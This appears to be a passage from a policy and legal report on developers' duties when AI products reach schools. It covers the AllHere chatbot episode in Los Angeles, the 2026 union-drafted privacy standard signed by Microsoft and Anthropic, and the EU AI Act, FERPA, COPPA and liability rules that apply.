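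Chris Whiteley, a senior software director whom AllHere laid off that April, gave a very different account in *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024). He said Ed put pupils' personal information into every prompt, even when the question didn't require it, and that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad. In response to "Hello", the chatbot gave the pupil's grades and progress towards graduation. He later said in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) that if a mother of ten asked about one child's timetable, Ed would process data about all ten.

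Whiteley had lost his job and described his treatment at AllHere as abusive, so he may have had a grievance. But he shared source code that, according to Keierleber, showed the chatbot sending prompts to foreign servers through a Microsoft AI service that worked with ChatGPT. This may not have broken the contract's rule on storage, since a server can process a prompt without keeping it. Whiteley said, however, that other companies did log the data.

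AllHere announced on June 14, 2024 that it had furloughed most of its staff. The Los Angeles school district said it turned off the company's chatbot, Ed, the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). The district later said it would restore Ed only when humans were overseeing it again, so AllHere seems to have lost human oversight, its main safeguard, when it ran out of money. A developer that had checked for this oversight only at the March launch would not have known whether it was still in place in June.

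AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September. That November, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). She pleaded not guilty. The case concerns nearly $10 million from investors, so even a conviction wouldn't establish what happened to pupils' data.

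The investigations that might have established it have made little public. The district's inspector general interviewed Whiteley in July 2024, and Carvalho promised a task force that would finish in about three months. Keierleber and Moore found that by March 2026 the task force had shared no findings and the inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 hadn't mentioned AllHere.

In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, reportedly in connection with the AllHere contract. At least one person associated with the company's transactions was cooperating with prosecutors (Education Week, 2026). Carvalho resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing and had not been charged by then (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*). No charges against him or official findings about the data appear to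 have become public since. In September the district paused students' use of generative AI (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

It isn't publicly known what Microsoft or OpenAI knew about Ed. The prompts passed through Microsoft's service, while OpenAI may have received no text. Automated monitoring probably wouldn't have alerted either company, because a friendly chatbot that tells a parent about a child's grades doesn't look like abuse. AllHere's agreement with the district determined whether it was acceptable to process those grades in Sweden or Japan, and neither company had any obvious reason to read that agreement.

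An audit would have had a better chance of catching the problem. An auditor who typed "Hello" into a test account and looked at the prompt that AllHere's software sent to the model would have seen the unnecessary personal data within minutes. OpenAI now advises vendors to take "heightened care" with minors' data, so an auditor today would have good grounds to object.

Checking AllHere's finances seems less promising, because prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin deceived investors who had much more reason to look closely. Asking what the company had built before might have worked better, though the district could have done that more easily than OpenAI could. An observer quoted in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) saw no evidence that AllHere had experience connecting schools' data systems, and guessed that the job could cost ten times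 what the district was paying.

Suspending AllHere would probably have done pupils little harm, since hardly anyone seems to have been using Ed, but it wouldn't have recovered data already sent abroad. Whiteley may have been the developer's best chance of finding out in time. In the weeks before the collapse he wrote to the district, its inspector general and state education officials, and he says none of them replied until the story was in the press. If he had also sent the code to Microsoft or OpenAI, and somebody there had read it, they could have asked AllHere to explain it while the company still had engineers.

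## What have developers promised schools in the teachers' union agreements of 2026?

In autumn 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic signed up to a privacy and safety standard drawn up by a teachers' union. Once the standard is part of a school district's contract, the district can enforce it against the company, which it can't do with the rules that developers set for vendors. But the standard seems to apply only to products that a company supplies directly to schools, so it probably wouldn't help a pupil who uses a tutoring company's product.

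### How the agreements came about

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is a union with about 1.8 million members. In July 2025, AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. AFT named Microsoft as the lead partner in the $23 million project, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive.

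The academy also worked on "gold standards" for companies that want to do business with schools. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, reports that AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said in May that the academy's own funders had held back from signing the standards because they would have to change their products.

Microsoft signed first, on September 7, and the unions announced the deal two days later. By then, New York City and Los Angeles had suspended pupils' use of many AI tools, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to reassure schools. Anthropic's signed copy appears to date from October, and the agreement took effect when the unions announced it on November 10.

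OpenAI doesn't appear to have signed. In September, Weingarten said OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness", according to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI had not answered Gioino's questions. On December 2, Keierleber named only Microsoft and Anthropic as having adopted the standard.

### Whether a district has to opt in

Each agreement is between the academy and the company, so a district has no rights under it until its own contract includes the terms. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet, offers the terms to every US district from November 1, with no need to renegotiate or renew a contract. Gioino reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further, saying the protections would take effect for every district whether or not it did anything. But the signed text applies only to customers that have "opted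 in", so a district that wants the protections should ask for them in writing.

Few districts had done so by early December. Microsoft told Keierleber that about two dozen had expressed interest, out of roughly 13,000 in the country.

Anthropic's version seems to work differently. *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), which relies on AFT's announcement, reports that the standard automatically applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) also reports that it applies to existing agreements. Yet the text Anthropic signed has the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's. Anthropic may have agreed to treat all these districts as having opted in, but a cautious district would confirm that too.

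The National Academy for AI Instruction's signed agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft share a preamble, definitions, exclusions and a two-year term. The Microsoft agreement includes notes on the company's own products, and one note exempts two public-speaking tools from the limits on tracking and biometric data. The terms detailed below are from the version Microsoft signed of the Academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026).

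### What the companies agreed to

A company can't use data from pupils, educators or districts to train, benchmark or otherwise improve an AI model. This ban also covers data with names removed and data the company already holds, and it continues after the agreement ends. If the academy requests it, a senior officer must confirm in writing each year that the company has complied.

This protects children's work but also makes it harder for a developer to find and fix bad teaching. Suppose Claude often gave teachers worksheets with the wrong method for dividing fractions. Anthropic apparently couldn't use their conversations with Claude to measure how often this happened or to train the next model to do better. Even analyzing grouped summaries, like Clio's, might break the rule, because the ban covers aggregated data.

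The standard also requires the company to pay, within 12 months, for an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. The company can't choose the researchers or delay publication. The researchers can use public datasets or properly authorised studies, but the company doesn't have to hand over pupils' conversations.

The rules are looser for usage records, or telemetry, which the standard defines as technical and operational data that nobody could reasonably link to a particular student or educator. A company may connect these records to a district and use them for debugging, security and improving products. It can't use them to train generative models, profile users or infer their behaviour.

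Sparks (2026) points out in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that removing names may not be enough to protect students' privacy. AI models can often identify people in anonymised data by comparing background facts and writing styles, though researchers haven't tested this on student data. The risk depends on what a company counts as telemetry, because an essay about a family argument could identify its author even without a name, while a count of failed logins reveals little.

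A company is also "fully responsible and liable" for its subprocessors' handling of school data. It must publish a list of them and give districts a way to learn of new ones in advance. A district with a legitimate objection that the company can't resolve may cancel the affected product without penalty. So if Microsoft passed a district's data to another company and that company lost it, the district could hold Microsoft responsible without first working out which company was at fault.

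The company must report a data breach within 72 hours of learning of it or having reasonable grounds to suspect it. A breach means that someone has accessed, disclosed, altered or destroyed data without permission, so the deadline wouldn't apply to a cruel reply to a pupil. The company must maintain a way for students, educators and families to report that sort of harm, but the standard sets no deadline for an answer.

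The breach duty may also end sooner than the publicity suggests. Sparks describes it as permanent. One clause keeps it in force for as long as the company holds the district's data, but another ends it two years after termination, or earlier if the company no longer has the data.

The audits are mostly about security and management. The company must have an outside firm try to break into its systems every year, and must hold or be working towards several independent certifications. Microsoft doesn't yet have the certification for managing AI and aims to get it by the end of 2027, about eight months before the agreement ends. None of the audits requires a tester to pose as a 13-year-old and check the product's replies.

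The company must *allow* for meaningful human review, which is a narrower promise than AFT's announcement that AI "cannot make decisions without human oversight". If a teacher saves 30 proposed marks without reading the essays, the company has kept its promise as long as the teacher could have checked them. The standard does include a rule against automated grading without review, but it makes the academy responsible for teaching that rule to educators.

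### Safety monitoring and missing records

The standard's ban on using pupils' data has an exception for safety and security. A company may process data, such as a worrying message, when this is reasonably necessary to detect, investigate or prevent harm, including self-harm, grooming, bullying and threats of violence.

The company must use as little data as it reasonably can and keep it only as long as the safety purpose or the law requires. It must keep records so auditors can see what it did, and it has the burden of proving that the exception applies. The company may be able to keep a conversation it still needs for an investigation, even after a district tells it to delete data.

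Suppose a company that had signed the standard sold its own maths tutor directly to a district, and the 13-year-old typed her message into it. A classifier could scan the message, and a reviewer could read it if necessary. If the classifier missed the message, the company could use it to improve the classifier.

It's less clear whether the company could use the message to train the tutor itself to reply better. The exception allows a company to improve a "safeguard", even one within a larger model. But it doesn't allow general improvement of a generative model, and the annual statement must confirm that nothing learned from the data has passed from safety systems into any other model or product. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the company to fix the classifier and write artificial examples for the tutor that aren't based on what the girl wrote.

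The exception permits monitoring but doesn't require the company to tell the school what it finds. The company has to evaluate its protections for high-risk topics, including its crisis procedures. A district that wants a phone call when a pupil may be in danger should still put that in its contract.

When a company offers zero data retention, it stores no prompts or replies. The academy is then "solely responsible" for keeping any records it needs, and must acknowledge this in writing. The standard's example is OpenAI's zero-retention service, although OpenAI hasn't signed. The clause names only the academy, but a district with the same arrangement would be in a similar position. If it bought directly from the company and kept no records itself, it would have no vendor's log to rely on.

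### Products that fall outside the standard

The standard covers generative AI products that are designed and marketed mainly for students, educators and administrators, and that people log in to under an agreement between the school body and the signatory company. It excludes general-purpose office, search, cloud and development products, even if schools use them.

The invented maths tutor is clearly meant for education, and pupils log in to it. But the district bought it from a reseller and has no agreement with the developer. The developer sells access to a model through an API, which looks like a development or cloud product. On this reading, the developer could sign the standard and still have no obligations to the district when a pupil uses the tutor.

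One argument for a wider reading is Sparks's report that the security rules extend to data processed by outside vendors "like Khanmigo or PowerSchool" (Khanmigo is an AI tutor). This may be right where such a vendor works for Microsoft, since subprocessors have to meet the same security standards. But the tutoring company is the developer's customer and doesn't process anything on the developer's behalf.

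A lawyer for the district could also point to the definition of student data, which includes any information directly related to an identifiable student and isn't expressly limited to products designed for education. The agreement's guiding principle, "When in doubt, protect the students, families, and educators", might help too. But the ten principles bind a company only for the educational products it provides to a customer that has opted in, and the exclusions were added "for the avoidance of doubt", so the narrower reading seems considerably stronger.

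| Product | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|
| Claude for Teachers under a district's agreement with Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude for Teachers on a teacher's individual account | Probably not, because no school body is a party |
| Microsoft's AI tools made for classrooms, after the district opts in | Yes |
| A general office assistant that a school also uses | No |
| A tutoring company's product built on a developer's API | Probably not |
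| The same product, if the tutoring company signed and sold it directly to a district that opted in | Yes |

The last row suggests that the standard could reach more pupils if other companies signed it, which it allows. If the tutoring company signed, the district could hold it responsible for all its subprocessors, which could include the cloud platform, and the developer if it received pupils' text. The reseller might still cause difficulty, because the standard refers to schools that license a product from the signing company.

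The limits matter more for Anthropic than for Microsoft. Anthropic offers Claude for Teachers only to educators, and pupils mostly use Claude through vendors' products, which the standard probably doesn't cover. The agreement therefore covers what teachers type and upload, but perhaps nothing that pupils write to Claude.

Education Week (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested teachers could use its tools to analyse class lists, test results and attendance. In August, Anthropic clarified that uploading student work without the district's approval might break federal privacy law, according to Sparks. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* describes a version in which the district manages the accounts and holds the privacy agreement. Teachers who signed up individually with a school email address move to this version when their district joins, which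 would probably bring them under the standard.

### Remedies, and how long they last

Once the terms are in a district's contract, the district can end the contract over a serious breach that the company fails to fix, and it can seek damages. But the district has only the remedies that the contract or the law already provides. For example, if its contract with Microsoft limits damages to a year's fees, the standard doesn't appear to remove that limit.

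The academy can enforce the standard without waiting for a district to act. It must first give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem, with no set maximum, and discuss any disagreement with senior staff. If that fails, the academy or AFT can expel the company from the standard and announce the expulsion publicly. Either can also go to court immediately to prevent serious continuing harm.

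Only the academy and, in some cases, AFT can enforce the promises about family guides and the independent study. Parents get no right of their own to sue under the agreement. The company promises to defend the academy and AFT if a district or user sues them over one of its educational products, but it makes no similar promise to districts.

The agreement lasts two years, and both sides must renew it in writing. A company can leave early with 60 days' notice, without giving a reason. The bans on selling data and using it for training would still apply to data the company had already received.

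For everything else, a district is safer if the terms are in its own contract. If the academy expels a company, the company remains bound by those terms. The standard doesn't include the same assurance for a company that leaves voluntarily, but terms in a district's contract would normally last as long as the contract does. A district that hasn't yet added the terms might find that the company no longer offers them.

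### What the critics object to

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, welcomed the unions' effort but argued that they should never have had to make it. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach* reports his view that the deal leaves schools to enforce a contract, which they "are not in a position to do." He wants laws that state attorneys general and families can enforce against the whole industry.

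The Los Angeles chatbot case gives some support to this objection. The district's contract had rules about pupils' data, but the district has apparently published no findings on whether its vendor broke them. A small district with one part-time technology officer is unlikely to do better against Microsoft. The academy can help by checking certifications and demanding the annual statement, but it won't know what happened in a particular classroom unless someone tells it.

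The signatories mostly agree that a law would be better. Weingarten wants the standard written into law and has said that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list." Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that companies have to act until lawmakers do. The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, argues that the right to end a contract and seek damages gives districts new leverage. These are fair replies to the charge that the agreement is worthless, but they leave open who will help a district use its new rights.

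Adoption is voluntary for companies too, and Google may be the most important one missing. Keierleber calls it the leading vendor of education technology in American schools but doesn't list it among the companies that have joined. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, told him that this was far from the first industry-led effort of its kind.

Funding is another concern, because the academy would have to act against its own lead partner if Microsoft broke the standard. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's grant to AFT is part of a $4 billion initiative that also gives the company's AI tools to teachers and students, so Microsoft has a clear interest in a friendly relationship. The Independent reports the unions' reply that educators, not the funders, design and lead the training, which includes tools from several companies. Weingarten said in May that the companies had kept their promise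 not to influence the curriculum. That is somewhat reassuring about the training, but nobody yet knows whether the academy would expel a funder. AFT's separate power to expel a company helps a little, since the union presumably depends less on the companies' money than the academy does.

Some parents think the agreement does too little about AI's effects on children's learning and well-being. Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn who campaigned for the city's moratorium, called it "a giant nothingburger" for that reason. Golin questions whether pupils should be using these products at all, and wants schools to pause generative AI for five years. The standard addresses one well-being concern by banning chatbots designed to make pupils emotionally dependent. It does much less about learning, because a company could comply with every clause and still sell a tutor that didn't teach children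 anything.

The union leaders don't treat the agreement as proof that AI is ready for young children. Mulgrew supports New York's moratorium and wants trained teachers to examine the products before the city considers lifting it. Weingarten wants to keep all AI tools for pupils out of elementary schools, including those made by companies that signed the agreement.

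## What duties does the law place on the developer before harm occurs?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor American student privacy law requires a developer to monitor how schools use its model when another company sells the product. The AI Act mainly requires the developer to inform the companies that build on its model, although developers of the most capable models must also track and report serious incidents. American student privacy law puts most of the duties on the school and the vendor.

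### Three roles in the AI Act

The AI Act gives companies duties according to their role. A company that develops a model such as Claude or GPT, which is made for many kinds of task, is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds a product on the model is the provider of an AI system. The deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority", except for private purposes, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*.

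If the invented maths tutor were sold in Europe, the developer would be the model's provider, the tutoring company the system's provider, the reseller a distributor and the school the deployer. One company can have two roles. For example, OpenAI provides both the model and the system when Estonian schools use ChatGPT Edu.

The provider of a high-risk system has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also have a plan for collecting and analysing information about the system's performance after sale. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

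A school that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. When a vendor supplies the system, the vendor is the provider. The Act doesn't require the school or the vendor to forward the report to the model's developer.

### High-risk uses in education

The Act lists four education uses as high-risk, in wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute:

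- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

An ordinary maths tutor probably isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish assessments that count towards a grade or qualification from feedback that helps a pupil improve. Only the assessments fall under the second item on the list. A tutor can therefore correct a pupil's fractions and make the next exercise harder without becoming high-risk. But the draft also gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report with grades after each unit. If teachers use those reports to decide final grades, the assistant is high-risk.

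This reading is somewhat generous to vendors, because the Act expressly includes evaluations that steer learning, and adjusting the next exercise to a pupil's results looks a lot like steering. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The marking assistant that proposed marks for 30 essays would be high-risk if the marks counted towards a final grade, even if a teacher approved each one. The draft extends the first item to courses within a school, so a tool that assigned 12-year-olds to the top maths class would also be high-risk if that class counts as a separate course.

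Some tools, such as one that checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous questions, are exempt because they have little influence on decisions. A tool that profiles individual pupils doesn't qualify for this exemption.

The Act also bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or voice. An AI tutor that used the webcam to judge whether a pupil was bored would therefore be illegal. A classifier that checks the words "i dont want to be here anymore" for signs of self-harm uses no biometric data, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. Even if it did, the safety exception might apply.

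### How Article 25 moves responsibility

A company or school can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. Under Article 25 this happens if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

In the first case, the companies can divide the duties differently by contract.

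Suppose the tutoring company sells its tutor only for practice, and a school starts counting the tutor's weekly scores as 30% of the final grade. The school has arguably changed the tutor's purpose and become its provider. It would then need technical documentation for software it didn't write.

The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and access for testing, where relevant. But the original provider does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

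The developer can therefore avoid both the provider's role and the duty to help by excluding high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require more than a line in the terms of service. A company that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too. A written ban on exam marking, for example, doesn't work if the company's marketing or examples promote that use, such as by advertising a school that marks exams with the system.

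The draft is about AI systems, and a model accessed through an API may not count as one. But in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss applies this part of the draft to companies that sell API access to language models.

If the draft's reasoning is right, Anthropic could be treated as the provider of a high-risk system unless it excludes admissions decisions and exam marking in Europe. Its usage policy requires human review of those uses instead of excluding them. Review is probably better for pupils than a ban that nobody enforces, but it might not keep Anthropic from being treated as the provider.

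When a vendor builds a high-risk product on someone else's model, another part of Article 25 requires the vendor and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. This part doesn't include the exception for developers that forbid high-risk use. If the tutoring company bought the model through a cloud platform, it's unclear whether the agreement should be with the platform, the developer or both.

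This rule exempts components released under a free and open-source licence, except general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could make an agreement with everyone who had downloaded its model, unless the licence itself counted as one.

The 2026 amendments made breaches of the duties to help and to have a written agreement punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

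### What the developer owes under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whether or not anyone uses them for high-risk purposes. The developer must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own obligations. The developer can still protect trade secrets.

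Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12 Transparency Information Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (b)* sets out the minimum contents of the developer's documentation, which include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable use policies. The tutoring company could use this to check whether the developer allows products for children. A school has no right to the same documents, because it isn't building a product with the model. Article 53 also doesn't require the tutoring company to tell the developer how the tutor performs with real pupils.

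Developers that release a model under a genuinely open licence and publish its details don't have to provide this documentation, unless the model is among the most capable.

Article 55 of the Act adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the added duties as testing the model, reducing systemic risks, keeping the model secure, and monitoring, reporting and addressing serious incidents.

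Article 55 comes closest to a duty to monitor downstream use, because it requires a developer to report serious incidents it learns of to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A serious incident can be a death or serious harm to someone's health, so it could include a suicide attempt that followed an AI tutor's reply. A developer that learned of such an attempt would have to report it even if another company sold the tutor.

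It is much less clear how hard the developer has to look for serious incidents. If an AI tutor runs on Amazon Bedrock, the developer has no conversations to search. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, calls for checking sources such as news reports and making it easier for companies that build on the model to report incidents. A developer could do both without knowing which schools use its model. Bad teaching would not count as a serious incident.

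The Commission has begun asking developers about their incidents. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. They postponed the high-risk rules for education from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of these standards had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

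| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition in education |
| August 2, 2025 | Developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are talking to an AI; enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| December 2, 2027 | The high-risk rules for education, including Article 25 |
| August 2, 2030 | The high-risk rules for older systems meant for public authorities |

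*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI wasn't postponed. This duty falls on the tutoring company, as the provider of the system.

The last date matters because the high-risk rules don't automatically apply to systems already on the market. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider can keep selling a type of system without meeting the new requirements if one unit was lawfully on the market in time. A vendor that released an essay-marking tool in November 2027 could sell it to additional state schools until August 2030, if they count as public authorities. That deadline doesn't apply to private schools.

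The vendor loses this protection if it significantly changes the tool's design. That could happen quickly, because developers retire old models and vendors have to replace them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change. The Commission is preparing guidelines on when a modification is substantial. Until those are final, it will be hard to tell whether replacing the model in a marking tool brings the tool under the high-risk rules.

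### FERPA and the "school official" exception

American law approaches the problem through privacy. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), schools that receive money from the US Department of Education generally need consent from a student's parent, or from the student if they are 18 or older, before sharing the student's education records.

Schools can share records with a vendor without asking every parent by treating the vendor as a "school official". The vendor must do work that the school would otherwise give to its own staff. The school must keep direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records, and its annual notice to parents must explain who counts as a school official. The vendor can use the records only for the purpose they were shared for, and can't pass them on without authority.

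The girl's conversations with the tutor could be education records under FERPA if the tutoring company keeps them on the district's behalf under her account number. The company may send her words to a model if it does so for the district and for the same educational purpose. Using them to train the developer's next model would serve the developer's own purpose, which the exception doesn't cover. FERPA is less strict about data once everything that could identify a pupil has been properly removed.

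Under FERPA, a district answers to the Department of Education if pupils' records are mishandled, and the department can in theory withdraw its funding. In the Los Angeles case, the district would therefore have had to answer for what AllHere did with pupils' records. A company that improperly passes on a district's records can lose access to them for at least five years. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that families can't sue under FERPA.

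FERPA does not require a developer to look for harmful replies. A developer that wants to read pupils' conversations to improve its model must first show that it is doing so for the school.

### COPPA after the 2025 amendments

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13, so it doesn't protect the 13-year-old in the example, though it would protect a 12-year-old in the same maths class. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote the detailed rule under COPPA and amended it in 2025. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

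COPPA applies to the "operator" of an online service if the service is directed to children or the operator knows it is collecting a child's data. For the maths tutor, the operator is the tutoring company, which must tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent. FTC guidance allows a school to consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The FTC considered writing this into the rule in 2025 but left it as guidance.

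A developer that only processes text for the tutoring company is usually that company's service provider and doesn't have to contact parents itself. That could change if the developer used the text for its own purposes. Under the amended rule, a company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Sending a question to the model that answers it is presumably integral to an AI tutor, but the FTC said that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI is not integral.

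The amendments also require the tutoring company to have a written security programme and a written data retention policy, and they bar it from keeping children's data indefinitely. Before it shares data with the developer or a cloud platform, it must take reasonable steps to check that the recipient can protect the data, and it must get written assurances. The tutoring company therefore has a duty to investigate the developer, which is the reverse of the duty in question.

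### The FTC's cases

In 2023 the FTC brought a case against Edmodo, which ran an online platform for classes. The agency alleged that Edmodo had collected children's data without valid parental consent, used the data for advertising, and left schools and teachers to obtain consent with little explanation of what that involved. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. The order also required Edmodo to delete models or algorithms it had built from data collected without consent from parents or schools.

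The Edmodo case makes it difficult for a vendor to argue that teachers were responsible for obtaining consent. The FTC might also demand deletion from a developer that trained a model on children's data without permission, as it did from Edmodo. Deleting a large language model would cost far more than deleting what Edmodo had built.

The case against Illuminate Education, which made software for managing pupils' records, was about security. The FTC alleged that in December 2021 a hacker used the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier to access the data of 10.1 million students. Some districts weren't told of the breach for nearly two years. In a settlement announced in December 2025, Illuminate agreed to improve its security, delete data it didn't need and follow a public retention schedule. The data was stored on another company's cloud servers, but the FTC acted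 only against Illuminate.

In both cases the FTC took action against the education company. Neither case involved a vendor passing pupils' words to a language model, so they don't establish that a developer would avoid enforcement in that situation.

The FTC is now investigating developers directly. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies and was said to be interested in safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is using its general power against unfair or deceptive practices and hasn't said that schools are part of the inquiry.

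That power could still matter for schools, because it can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If Anthropic never carried out the audits it promises, the FTC could argue that the promise was deceptive. The same argument would be much harder to make against OpenAI, which only reserves the right to audit. The law may therefore be riskier for developers that promise more, which would give them a reason to promise less.

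### Colorado's separate duties for developers and deployers

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to tell the state's attorney general and known deployers when they discovered it. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including those about access to education. The developer must give deployers information about the system's intended uses and limitations. The deployer must tell people that it uses the system. After an unfavourable decision, it must also explain the outcome and offer a review by a person. A tool that ranks applicants to a selective school could fall under the law, but one that helps students with fractions almost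 certainly doesn't.

Colorado has moved closer to the European approach, in which the developer supplies information and the organisation closest to the decision deals with the people affected. Its earlier law would have required more of developers.

### Both systems applied to the maths tutor

| Duty | EU, tutor used only for practice | EU, tutor sold for grading, from December 2027 | United States |
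|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Developer, for the tutoring company | Developer and tutoring company | Tutoring company, on security and retention of under-13s' data |
| Monitor | Developer, for serious incidents, if the model is among the most capable | The same, plus the tutoring company and the school | Nobody has to monitor the quality or safety of replies under FERPA or COPPA |
| Report | Developer, to the AI Office, in the same cases | The same, plus the tutoring company and the school | Tutoring company, for data breaches, mainly under state law and its contract |
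| Obtain consent | The AI Act leaves this to data protection law | The same | Tutoring company, from parents or the school, for under-13s |

These laws barely address the girl's message. In Europe, a tutor used only for practice isn't high-risk, so the AI Act doesn't require the tutoring company to monitor how it responds to distressed pupils. The developer's duty under Article 55 starts with a serious incident, by which time she may already have been harmed. In the United States, COPPA doesn't cover her because she is 13, and FERPA protects the confidentiality of her words but doesn't require anyone to respond to them.

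A developer has a clear duty to monitor use in schools only when it provides the high-risk system itself. If OpenAI sold European schools its own tool for marking final exams after December 2027, it would have to monitor how the tool performed and report serious incidents to the AI Office. If a vendor sold the same tool built on OpenAI's model, the vendor would have to monitor it and report serious incidents to a national authority. OpenAI would have to give the vendor documents and assistance, and would still have its general duties under Article 55. This gives a developer that wants fewer obligations a good reason to leave exam marking to vendors, even if it could build a safer tool itself.

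## When is a developer liable for harm done through another company's product?

A pupil can sue a developer even though she has no contract with it. Her claim is strongest if the model itself was defective, or if the developer took a substantial part in designing the product that harmed her. No American court appears to have reached a final decision on such a claim about a language model. The EU's rules are clearer. A new directive treats software as a product and makes suppliers of defective components liable.

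### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the pupil must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. Judges sometimes assess carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected cost of the harm it would have prevented. Suppose $200,000 of extra testing would have cut the chance of a serious injury from 5% to 1%, and a court would value the injury at $10 million. The testing would have prevented an expected $400,000 of harm, so skipping it looks careless. In practice, nobody has such exact figures, and a jury mostly has to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

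Product liability depends on whether a product is defective rather than on the manufacturer's conduct, so a manufacturer that took care can still be liable. This distinction is often smaller for design flaws, because many American states require the injured person to show that a safer design was feasible.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence is the better basis for claims against model developers because it is more flexible and takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. But Ramakrishnan wants courts to add a rule that would let a jury hear a case involving a clear malfunction without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help a family who could show what the tutor wrote but not how the developer had trained it.

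### When the maker of a part is liable

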